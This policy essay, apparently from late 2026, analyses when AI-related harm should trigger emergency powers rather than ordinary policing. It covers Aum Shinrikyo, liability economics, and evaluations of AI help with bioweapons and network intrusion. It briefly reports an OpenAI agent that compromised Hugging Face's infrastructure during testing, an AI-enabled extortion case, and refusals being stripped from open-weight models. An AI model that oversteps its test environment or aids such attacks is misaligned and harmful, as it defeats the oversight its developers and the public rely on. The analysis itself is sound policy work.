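An air crash that kills 150 people does more harm than the theft of a pathogen that has not yet infected anyone, but the theft is the better reason for emergency action because an emergency order can only affect what happens next. The four further tests therefore concern future harm, which a death toll does not measure. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* includes versions of the first three among the characteristics that make a risk systemic.

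The test of speed compares how quickly the harm would unfold with how quickly the ordinary authorities could interrupt it. In many places a judge can approve an urgent search warrant within hours, but a request for evidence from a foreign government may take months. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that copied itself between computers. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours, too fast for any court to stop it, and American officials later put the damage at about $10 billion.

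The test of irreversibility should be whether anyone could contain the cause and repair the damage. Every death is irreversible, so simply asking whether a harm can be undone would add nothing to a threshold based on the number of deaths. A power station failure would not meet the test if engineers could restart the station, but the spread of a contagious virus or of copied model weights could, because nobody can recall them. The EU code gives developers that sign it two days to report that their model was involved in a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, compared with ten days to report its involvement in a death.

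Spread is whether one cause could do harm in many places at once. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Aviation authorities around the world then grounded the whole fleet, because every aircraft of that type used the same flight-control software and might fail the same way. AI models raise a stronger version of this worry, because thousands of businesses may depend on a single model and would all be exposed to any fault in it.

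Whether society can recover by its usual means depends on the place as well as the event. A large city's hospitals could treat 60 people with severe burns, with some help from neighbouring cities, but a remote island's could not. The United Nations' disaster-reduction office used this idea in 2009 when it defined a disaster as a disruption that "exceeds the ability of the affected community or society to cope" using its own resources.

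The code also mentions "asymmetric impact", where a few people cause disproportionate harm. This is a poor test for separating crime from catastrophe because AI-enabled crime already has this feature, as the Claude Code extortion case showed.

All four tests can reasonably be criticized for relying on forecasts, since an official who wants to act can usually find a frightening one. A threshold based on actual deaths would be easier to check, but officials could use the power only after those people had died. A number works better as a minimum for predicted harm, and officials would still need evidence for the prediction.

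### Four hard cases

NotPetya would have met the definition because it was very large and fast and hit many systems at once, even though most victims recovered within weeks. It is less clear whether other cases would meet it.

| Case | Very large? | Too fast for ordinary procedure? | Hard to reverse? | Many systems at once? | Beyond usual recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of small scams that cost billions | Only as a total | No | For many victims | Many victims, but separate causes | No |
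| Ransomware closes one hospital group | Possibly | Yes | Mostly not | No | Not while other hospitals can take the patients |
| A failed attempt at a contagious biological weapon | Yes, if a second attempt worked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A power cut that kills twelve people | No | Yes | No | One grid | No |

The scams are crime rather than a catastrophic threat. The FBI's total for 2025 is very large only because it adds up about a million separate complaints. While police investigate the pattern behind them, banks can still protect future victims' money.

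The legal texts do not clearly separate large-scale fraud from catastrophe. SB 53 requires a "single incident" but does not define the term, and the crimes it covers include theft by false pretence committed by a model without supervision. If one autonomous agent swindled 200,000 people out of $10,000 each, a lawyer could plausibly argue that the $2 billion loss came from a single incident. The Kill Switch Act is broader, because its damage trigger is not limited to a single incident and covers conduct unintended by "a developer or operator". Developers do not intend their models to help with fraud, so on a broad reading, $100 million of ordinary scams run through one model might expose it to a shutdown order. Congress could easily fix this by limiting the trigger to cases where the system acts against its user's wishes.

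Ransomware in hospitals is the closest of the four cases to the threshold. When criminals attacked Ireland's health service in May 2021, staff shut down its computers nationwide and went back to pen and paper, and full recovery took about four months. Patients suffered from cancelled appointments and delayed treatment, but hospitals kept treating emergencies. An attack on one hospital group is a grave crime that calls for an urgent response from police, security specialists and neighbouring hospitals. If the same program were spreading through hospitals across a region, ambulances would have nowhere to take patients and the case would meet the definition. Officials would have to judge which situation they were in from how the program was spreading, because they could not wait for a death toll. Under the Chinese rules, an attack would reach the top level after only six hours if the affected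 systems counted as critical infrastructure.

When a biological weapon fails and kills nobody, the death toll is almost useless as a measure of the danger. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993 and infected nobody, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Less than two years later, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. A failed attempt remains a catastrophic threat while the people or the material are at large. Once the police have both, the danger is over and a court can try the offenders for the attempt. If an AI model helped them, officials also need to find out whether it is giving the same help to anyone else.

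In the case of the power cut, the death toll overstates the threat. Twelve deaths would exceed the figure in the Kill Switch Act if an AI system had caused the failure, but operators know how to restore a grid. After the blackout of April 2025, most of Spain and Portugal had electricity again by the next morning. The deaths call for an inquiry and perhaps lawsuits. The power cut would be a catastrophic threat only if the system that caused it were still connected and able to cause a larger one, and the operator could not switch it off.

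### Why there is no natural line

Records of terrorism show no gap between the many small attacks and the few enormous ones where a legislator could draw the line. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) studied attacks around the world since 1968 and found that their severity has a heavy tail. Very deadly attacks are rare, but far less rare than they would be if severity varied the way people's heights do. The number of attacks falls steadily as the number of deaths rises, and a single mathematical rule, a power law, describes the fall from about ten deaths up to the thousands killed on 11 September 2001.

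The share of attacks that kill at least *x* people is roughly proportional to 1/*x*<sup>1.4</sup>. For 1,000 hypothetical attacks that each kill at least 10 people, the table compares this rule with a thin-tailed alternative, an exponential curve with the same average of 35 deaths per attack.

| Deaths | Attacks at least this deadly, heavy tail | Attacks at least this deadly, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
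| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 379 | 670 |
| 50 | 105 | 202 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 1 or 2 | 0 |

For attacks that kill up to 50 people, the heavy-tailed world looks safer than the other, but it is the only one where any attack kills a thousand people. Of its 1,000 attacks, 40 kill 100 or more people, and they account for about 40% of all its deaths.

Halving the threshold from 100 people to 50, or from 1,000 to 500, multiplies the number of qualifying attacks by about 2.6. The curve has no bend that would mark where catastrophe begins. When California and New York lowered their threshold from 100 people to 50, they were deciding how often their laws should apply, and data could not have shown which figure was correct.

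Heavy tails also make it hard to judge an attack in progress. Under the same rule, attacks that reach 100 deaths kill 350 people in total on average, but half of them kill fewer than 165. A few very deadly attacks raise the average, and an official on the first day cannot tell whether the current attack is one of them. In the thin-tailed world, attacks that reach 100 deaths kill only 125 people on average, so waiting for more information would be much less dangerous.

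Curves other than the power law also fit. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, tried several heavy-tailed models on the same sort of data. They put the chance of at least one attack as deadly as 11 September in the four decades to 2007 at between 11% and 35%. Even a long record therefore leaves the frequency of the worst events very uncertain, and there is no record for catastrophes caused by AI.

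AI catastrophes may also follow a different pattern from bombings. A bomb goes off once, whereas a contagious pathogen or a self-copying program can keep causing new harm. Harm that grows until someone stops it may differ in kind from harm that stops by itself, and the tests of irreversibility and spread are a better guide to that difference than the number of deaths. But on the first day, an outbreak with three patients looks much the same whether or not it is going to die out.

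### Harm that builds up slowly

The definition so far concerns single events. Most writing on existential risk (the danger of human extinction or permanent collapse) also imagines a "decisive" event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" alternative, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance and economic disruption reinforce each other for years. They weaken institutions until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. If this is right, a government that treats every scam and data breach as minor may miss a catastrophe that develops gradually across many incidents.

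The EU code covers some gradual harm, since it includes manipulation of a whole population's beliefs, which would usually happen slowly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists both sudden and gradual loss of control among its six catastrophic risks. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude accumulated harm by requiring a single incident.

Supporters of the two-track proposal can accept that small harms may add up to a catastrophe and still oppose using emergency powers against them. An emergency order is useful when stopping something within a short period would prevent most of the harm. Slow damage to trust or the labour market has no such period, and a minister who shut down a model for 30 days would face the same problem afterwards. Legislatures might instead help through the kind of steady policy they already make, such as platform liability, security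 standards and support for workers, which they can debate and correct over the years. An emergency declared over a general decline would also have no obvious end, so the powers that came with it could continue indefinitely.

This reply works better for the years of accumulation than for the collapse that follows. In Kasirzadeh's account a triggering event sets off the collapse, and there may well be something for an emergency order to stop then. Accumulated harm also affects the test of recovery. Ransomware in one hospital group is manageable in an ordinary week, but may not be if criminals have already closed the hospitals next door. Officials therefore cannot draw a permanent line between crime and catastrophic threat, because the same attack becomes more dangerous as a society's reserves run down.

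Some harm falls between AI-enabled crime and catastrophic threats. The breaches at Japanese businesses in October 2026 were too many to treat as unrelated but too slow and scattered to call one event. The case for an emergency order depends on whether they had a common cause that someone could remove, such as a single model running on its developer's servers.

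## Why the worst threats cannot be left to punishment after the fact

Damages, fines and prison sentences prevent harm mainly by giving people a reason not to cause it. The second premise of the two-track argument is that this reason is too weak to guard against the worst threats. A careless company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and a determined attacker may not care about the penalty.

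### Shavell's factors at the scale of a catastrophe

The four considerations that Shavell used to compare liability with regulation do not all point the same way when the possible harm is enormous.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to whoever would face the lawsuit, so it works best when that party knows more about the risk than any official does. An AI developer usually does, since it trained and tested the model. But governments know more about who is trying to build weapons, because much of that information is secret, and nobody knows much about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

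Liability also depends on the party at fault being able to pay. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so once the harm exceeds its assets, the threat of a lawsuit stops growing. A company that could cause such harm also has less reason to buy full insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses that it could otherwise leave to its victims.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit similarly weakens deterrence. A developer that expects to face claims for only half of the harm it causes has roughly half the incentive to prevent it. After a biological attack, a court would have to decide whether a model's answers made any difference to an attacker who also had textbooks and a search engine and might have consulted several models.

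Liability costs less to run than regulation, even for catastrophes, because courts act only when someone complains of harm, while a regulator has to supervise every developer all the time, including the many that would never have caused harm.

Shavell thought that societies had generally chosen sensibly between liability and regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), showed why neither is always better. A regulator lacks perfect information, so its rules will be too strict for some firms and too lax for others, while liability deters firms less when they cannot pay damages or may never be sued. Using both is generally better than using either alone. On this view, a government that controls a dangerous activity in advance should still let victims sue afterwards.

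### A firm that cannot pay for the harm

Suppose a firm has $50 billion in assets and its product has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The firm could cut that chance to 0.1% by spending $5 billion.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm happens | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected loss at a 0.1% chance | $1 billion | $0.05 billion |
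| Saving from the precaution | $9 billion | $0.45 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Net result | $4 billion gained | $4.55 billion lost |

For society, the precaution is well worth its $5 billion cost, but a firm that considered only its own money would spend at most $450 million on it. The firm would need to have about $556 billion to lose before paying the full cost made financial sense.

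A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care, gives a slightly stronger incentive. If the courts treated the $5 billion precaution as the standard of proper care, a firm that took it would escape all liability and save $0.5 billion instead of $0.45 billion, which is still only a tenth of what the precaution costs.

The example depends on the firm's size. The largest technology companies are worth trillions of dollars on the stock market, so they seem to have enough to lose, but share prices are estimates of future profits, which would collapse after a catastrophe, just as the victims were bringing their claims. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because insurers would charge careless firms more, but they could not cover a loss of this size. Hurricane Katrina, one of the costliest events insurers have paid for, cost them roughly $100 billion in today's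 money.

The example also assumes that the firm cares only about money. Real directors also have reputations, consciences and families who would be exposed to the same dangers as everyone else, and some AI developers probably spend much more on safety than their fear of lawsuits would justify. This is a reasonable objection to using the example to predict what a particular company will do. But these motives are less reassuring across an industry, because one careless firm is enough to cause a catastrophe.

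### Attackers and the offence of preparing

The $50 billion firm at least responds to costs. Some attackers expect to die or believe the world is about to end, so they have little to lose from a life sentence. Others work for a government that will protect them. Even the rest face the same maximum sentence for ten deaths as for ten thousand.

However, criminal law can also apply before an attack. US federal law provides for up to life in prison for developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, and it covers attempts and conspiracies. British law has had the same maximum sentence for biological weapons offences since 1974, and preparing an act of terrorism has been a separate offence since 2006. If police know about a plan, these offences overcome much of the weakness of relying on punishment after the fact, because an arrest stops the plan even if the threat of punishment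 did not deter the planner.

Police still have to discover the preparation and then show what the person intended, which is difficult because much of the equipment and many of the early steps are the same as in legitimate research. AI companies may be able to help, since records from models that run on their own servers can reveal plans that would once have left no trace. But a company can notice something worrying and still decide that it is not serious enough to report, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. Offences of preparation also do nothing about accidents, where nobody planned the harm.

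### Aum Shinrikyo: Matsumoto to the Tokyo subway

The fullest record of police treating a catastrophic threat as an ordinary crime comes from Japan. Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga school in 1984, and Japan legally recognized it as a religious body in 1989. That November, its members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented opponents of the cult, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. The family was missing for almost six years. Aum began to research and produce chemical weapons in 1993, according to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff inquiry by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

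On the night of 27 June 1994, cult members sprayed sarin from a converted truck in Matsumoto, a city about 100 miles west of Tokyo. They were targeting three judges who were about to rule on a fraud claim that landowners had brought against the cult. All three judges fell ill and the court postponed its decision, as the cult had hoped. The gas killed seven people, injured hundreds, and left one woman in a coma from which she never recovered before her death in 2008.

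Police suspected her husband, Yoshiyuki Kono, who had been first to raise the alarm. He kept pesticides and photographic chemicals at home. Nobody could have made sarin from them, but he remained a suspect until cult members confessed the following year.

Other detectives found evidence pointing to the cult. Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?*, credits the Nagano prefectural police with tracing purchases of sarin ingredients to one of the cult's front companies within a month of the Matsumoto attack. On 9 July, people living near the cult's compound, close to Mount Fuji, reported a strange smell. The cult refused to let police into the compound, and the police did not pursue the matter. In October a detective disguised as a hiker collected soil from around the site, and by mid-November police chemists had found traces of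 sarin in it.

At that point the police had evidence that a group with a motive for the Matsumoto attack had handled the same nerve agent at a known address. They could hardly expect much better evidence of a catastrophic threat before an attack. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper reported the soil result on its front page on 1 January 1995. Police forces from several prefectures agreed to search the cult's buildings at the same time, and on 16 March a magazine predicted raids by early May. Meanwhile the cult had kidnapped and killed the brother of a woman who was trying to leave it.

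On the morning of 20 March, cult members released sarin on five trains on three Tokyo subway lines that met beneath the government district. Twelve people died at first, and the toll later rose to 14. Schreiber puts the injured at more than 600, while the Senate staff put them at 5,500. The staff also learned that Japanese police had evidence that the cult's leaders knew a raid was coming and attacked in the hope of disrupting the investigation and gaining time to destroy evidence.

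The raids began two days later, but the attacks did not stop at once. On 5 May cult members left a cyanide device in a toilet at Shinjuku station, one of the busiest in Tokyo. It failed, but chemists estimated that the gas could have killed at least 10,000 people. Police arrested Asahara on 16 May, and by early September they had searched some 300 places and arrested 398 followers. The government executed Asahara in 2018.

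### What held the Japanese police back

The delay has several explanations, and they support different conclusions. Japan's police were divided by prefecture. The Sakamoto family had disappeared in one, the sarin attack had happened in another, and the compound was in a third. Officers were wary of appearing to persecute a religion, and the cult encouraged that wariness by filing more than 60 lawsuits in the 18 months after its recognition. Until April 1995, Japan had no law against a private citizen making sarin. The Kobe earthquake of January 1995 killed more than 6,000 people and took up much of the government's attention. The Tokyo police did not have military protective suits until the week before the subway attack.

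None of this fully excuses the police. Schreiber quotes the journalist David Kaplan as saying that officers did not follow up complaints of fraud, intimidation, kidnapping and murder. In March 1994 cult members drugged and abducted an innkeeper to get his money, and police declined to intervene because his daughter, a believer, was with him. Properly investigating any of these complaints might have led to a search of the compound without any emergency power. According to Senate staff, Japanese experts believed this immunity had made the cult bolder. That fits Nagin's conclusions about deterrence and suggests that ordinary policing could have stopped Aum if it had started early enough.

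The case therefore supports the second premise less directly than it first appears. Japan's criminal law was adequate for most of what Aum did, but the police were slow to use it, and they might not have used a new power either. Japan already had a 1952 law that allowed a commission to dissolve violent organizations. In January 1997, even after the subway attack, the commission declined to dissolve Aum because it judged that the cult no longer posed a clear danger.

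A power with a definite trigger might still have helped. If officials had been required to decide within a day whether to enter a known address where a nerve agent had been found, they would have had to decide in November. Instead, the police spent four months preparing a raid, and news of it reached the cult.

Legal pressure also seems to have provoked both attacks. Members attacked Matsumoto to delay a judgment and the subway to delay a search. With a group like this, slow and visible legal action may be more dangerous than doing nothing or moving quickly. Luck kept the death toll down, because the cult had destroyed most of its sarin after the newspaper report and made the batch for the subway in a hurry. Experts told the Senate staff that tens of thousands of people could easily have died if the cult had prepared and spread the gas properly.

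### How much AI helps with biological weapons

Aum's biological programme failed, although the cult had about $1 billion in assets and several trained scientists, and even sent a mission to Zaire in 1992 to look for the Ebola virus. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), blamed a lack of practical skill. Danzig said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a person with the right training can make a chemical agent by following a recipe. If he is right, the important question about AI is whether it can supply practical skill as well as information.

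Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on basic tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The models had no safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

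Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Many AI users also got wrong answers from the models about which materials to use, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks and got further through the steps of each. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made people do worse, to 2.62, which would mean it helped them substantially.

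So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to settle the matter. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which may be the hardest parts for a real attacker, and used models that are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

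Developers had taken a more cautious view of some of the same models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models available to the trial's participants, with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon. The two positions are compatible because ruling out a danger requires much stronger evidence than a small trial that fails to find one.

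### What AI can do to a computer network

The evidence on hacking is stronger and has changed faster. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through one of them, a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published that December, reported results on a much harder network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

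*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, without human help. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

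In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) lists the test's limits, some of them serious. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems watching for intruders, and some standard security features were turned off for technical reasons. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, which is now unusual. The result is good evidence that a model can break into a fairly well-protected network by itself, but weak evidence about whether it could do so while a security team was trying to stop it.

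OpenAI gives its highest cyber rating, "Critical", to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level, and it gave the model the rating at launch in November 2026. AISI considers that its results support the rating.

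They mostly support the second condition, but evidence on the first is more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside company Irregular using real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges classed as hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. A developer's rating of its own model also needs some caution, because a developer that admits its model is dangerous is also advertising the model's ability.

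Most break-ins would still be ordinary crime, however skilled the model, unless they struck many essential services at once.

### The sceptics' reading and the reply

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes a common view of AI as a "normal technology", powerful but manageable with careful planning and regulation. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Nearly all the novices failed, with or without AI. Aum had more money and expertise than most terrorists will ever have, and its biological weapons still did not work. The simulated company had no defenders. By the time Aum succeeded with a chemical weapon, the Japanese police had had ordinary grounds to search its buildings for years. On this view, governments should properly enforce the laws against weapons and murder before they ask for new powers.

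Part of the reply is that Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released newer models. In AISI's tests, models went from a first, unreliable success on a weak network to complete success on a strong one in eight months. If models' biological ability improved that quickly, the results of even a careful trial could easily be out of date when published.

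The novices may also be the wrong people to study. Someone with laboratory training who lacks only one or two pieces of knowledge might gain more from a model than a beginner would. Hong and colleagues found no larger benefit among participants with more biology experience, but none of their participants had much experience.

Even modest help from AI can matter when the potential harm is very large. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack causing $1 trillion of harm has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If AI made the attack 1.4 times as likely, the expected loss would rise by $400 million a year, or by about $1.6 billion at the top of the trial's range. These sums would justify considerable spending on prevention, but they depend on the invented starting figure and on the assumption that results from simple laboratory tasks carry over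 to real attacks.

Sceptics have a better case against emergency powers than against prevention. Shavell's argument supports acting before the harm, and a government can do that through licensing or compulsory testing, well before any emergency. The $50 billion firm needs a rule requiring it to take the $5 billion precaution. An emergency power adds something only when the danger is discovered late and ordinary procedure would take longer than the time left. The Japanese police were in roughly that position after the soil tests of November 1994, although they did not know they had only four months.

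## Prevention that is neither policing nor emergency

The two-track proposal leaves out standing rules, a middle tier between police work and emergency orders. These rules apply every day to everyone in a defined class, whether or not anyone has done harm or is about to. Food hygiene codes and aircraft certification work this way. In AI, the class is usually the companies that develop the most capable models.

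| | Police work | Standing rule | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A suspected offence | Belonging to the class, for example by training a very large model | A credible catastrophic threat |
| Who bears it | The suspect | Every member of the class | Usually one company or system |
| When those affected can argue | At trial | Before legislators adopt the rule, and in court later | Mostly after the order takes effect |
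| How long it lasts | Until the case ends | Until legislators change it | A limited time |

The World Internet Conference report led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommends a similar division, with rapid containment where harms are frequent and spread fast, long-term monitoring where they build up slowly, and testing before deployment where they may be widespread and hard to reverse. On that view, the worst threats belong first to the middle tier, and emergency powers are for those it fails to stop.

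### Published plans and risk assessments

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act has imposed similar duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" |
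|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same as California | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Any size |
| Needs permission to release a model | No | No, but must file a disclosure statement | No, but must notify the European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

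The SB 53 text in AGORA requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from models it uses internally. Those models may be months ahead of anything the public can buy.

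Under these rules, a developer could publish a frank account of a dangerous model and then lawfully sell it, unless its own framework ruled that out. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have added a "kill switch" and third-party audits. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that a developer commits a violation by breaking its own framework, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes vagueness slightly harder by requiring developers to describe their methods "in detail".

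California's fines are small compared with the EU's. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU maximum is $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million.

The case for such light duties is that they produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, because they hold much of the expertise, and gives officials the means to check their claims. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and an attorney general can prove that a statement was false without waiting for a disaster.

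Checking takes staff, and New York's new oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Funding should be less of a problem than recruitment, because the law requires large developers to share the office's running costs.

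### Testing before release

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's June 2026 proposals for compulsory government testing, which differ on what should happen when a model fails. Under OpenAI's plan, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it, and a company could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. Anthropic's plan, modelled on aviation, would let the government block a release or reverse it. Blocking a release applies a standing rule, since every covered model faces the same test, but withdrawing a model that people already use is much closer to an emergency order.

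Testing can catch a model that gives expert help with a weapon or breaks into networks unaided, if the testers know what to look for. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how much AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's plan would also be limited by the centre's staffing. Because there are about five frontier developers to cover, Khan thinks the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors.

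Testing a model before release comes too late to guard against some dangers. The OpenAI agent that compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure was being tested when it did so. Rules against these dangers would have to cover how a company contains a model during development, which SB 53 addresses only through the company's own framework.

### Liability and insurance

To fill the gap, California has turned to public nuisance, an old civil wrong that covers conduct harming a whole community. States have used it against polluters and opioid makers, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026)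 reports that the state also alleges deceptive claims about safety. A court that finds a public nuisance can order the company to change its practices, so the suit could work as prevention even though it follows an incident.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to governing new technology through laws written for other purposes, and want Congress to create an expert agency. Their objection has some force here, because nuisance law gives developers very little advance guidance on how to run a test. However, of the two, only nuisance law was available in November 2026.

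The frontier statutes give victims little new legal recourse. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost its liability provisions after industry lobbying. The RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue over violations, though it does not change their existing rights.

Insurance could make AI developers more careful if insurers inspected them before agreeing to cover them. American nuclear power has a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators to carry private insurance and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, and caps their liability in return. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. A pool of five AI developers would have the same incentive but be much less able to cover losses, since a catastrophe that ruined one would probably sharply reduce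 the value of the others.

### Checks on users and on DNA orders

Finding a flaw in a program is the first step to either repairing or exploiting it, so a safeguard based only on the request will often refuse people who want to repair it. Under trusted access, the company confirms a user's identity, and sometimes their employer and purpose, before it unlocks a sensitive ability. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, mainly ones that build or defend widely used software. Two months earlier, OpenAI had begun a programme in which security professionals verify their identity to get fuller help with cyber work.

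Trusted access should keep out anonymous opportunists. It does nothing about open-weight models, and a criminal can buy a verified person's account, much as the attackers whom the NCSC described used resold access. Independent researchers and small firms, who often find the flaws, may also struggle to prove that they deserve trust.

DNA screening checks purchases of DNA rather than the use of AI. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence will usually need to buy pieces of DNA from a specialist supplier. The supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and ask the customer what the order is for. This works equally well whether the buyer took advice from a closed AI model, an open one or a textbook.

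Many suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, with uneven results. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that screening software missed many toxins redesigned with AI. The team then helped the software's makers fix it, and the improved versions caught about 97% of the redesigns most likely to work. Compulsory screening would be one of the cheapest rules in the middle tier, and it would barely affect ordinary AI products.

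### Restraint in 2026 without an emergency order

Companies can also limit their models' dangerous abilities without a rule requiring it. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing cyberattack material from its training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks it failed. But its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the product.

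The method matters because Moonshot made the model's weights public in November. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, but it is harder to add knowledge the model never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered biological weapons material from a model's training data and found that the model withstood long attempts to retrain it on that material. The filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering does little to stop a determined user who has the right documents.

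The other case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses with the help of their models and told the US government. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

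No official had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, and nobody lost access to a model. But the restraint was not purely voluntary, because both companies knew that the same government had forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June. Such a private request also has no published limits, and outsiders cannot judge whether the secrecy is justified. That December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wrote in favour of careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

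### Resilience, licensing or neither

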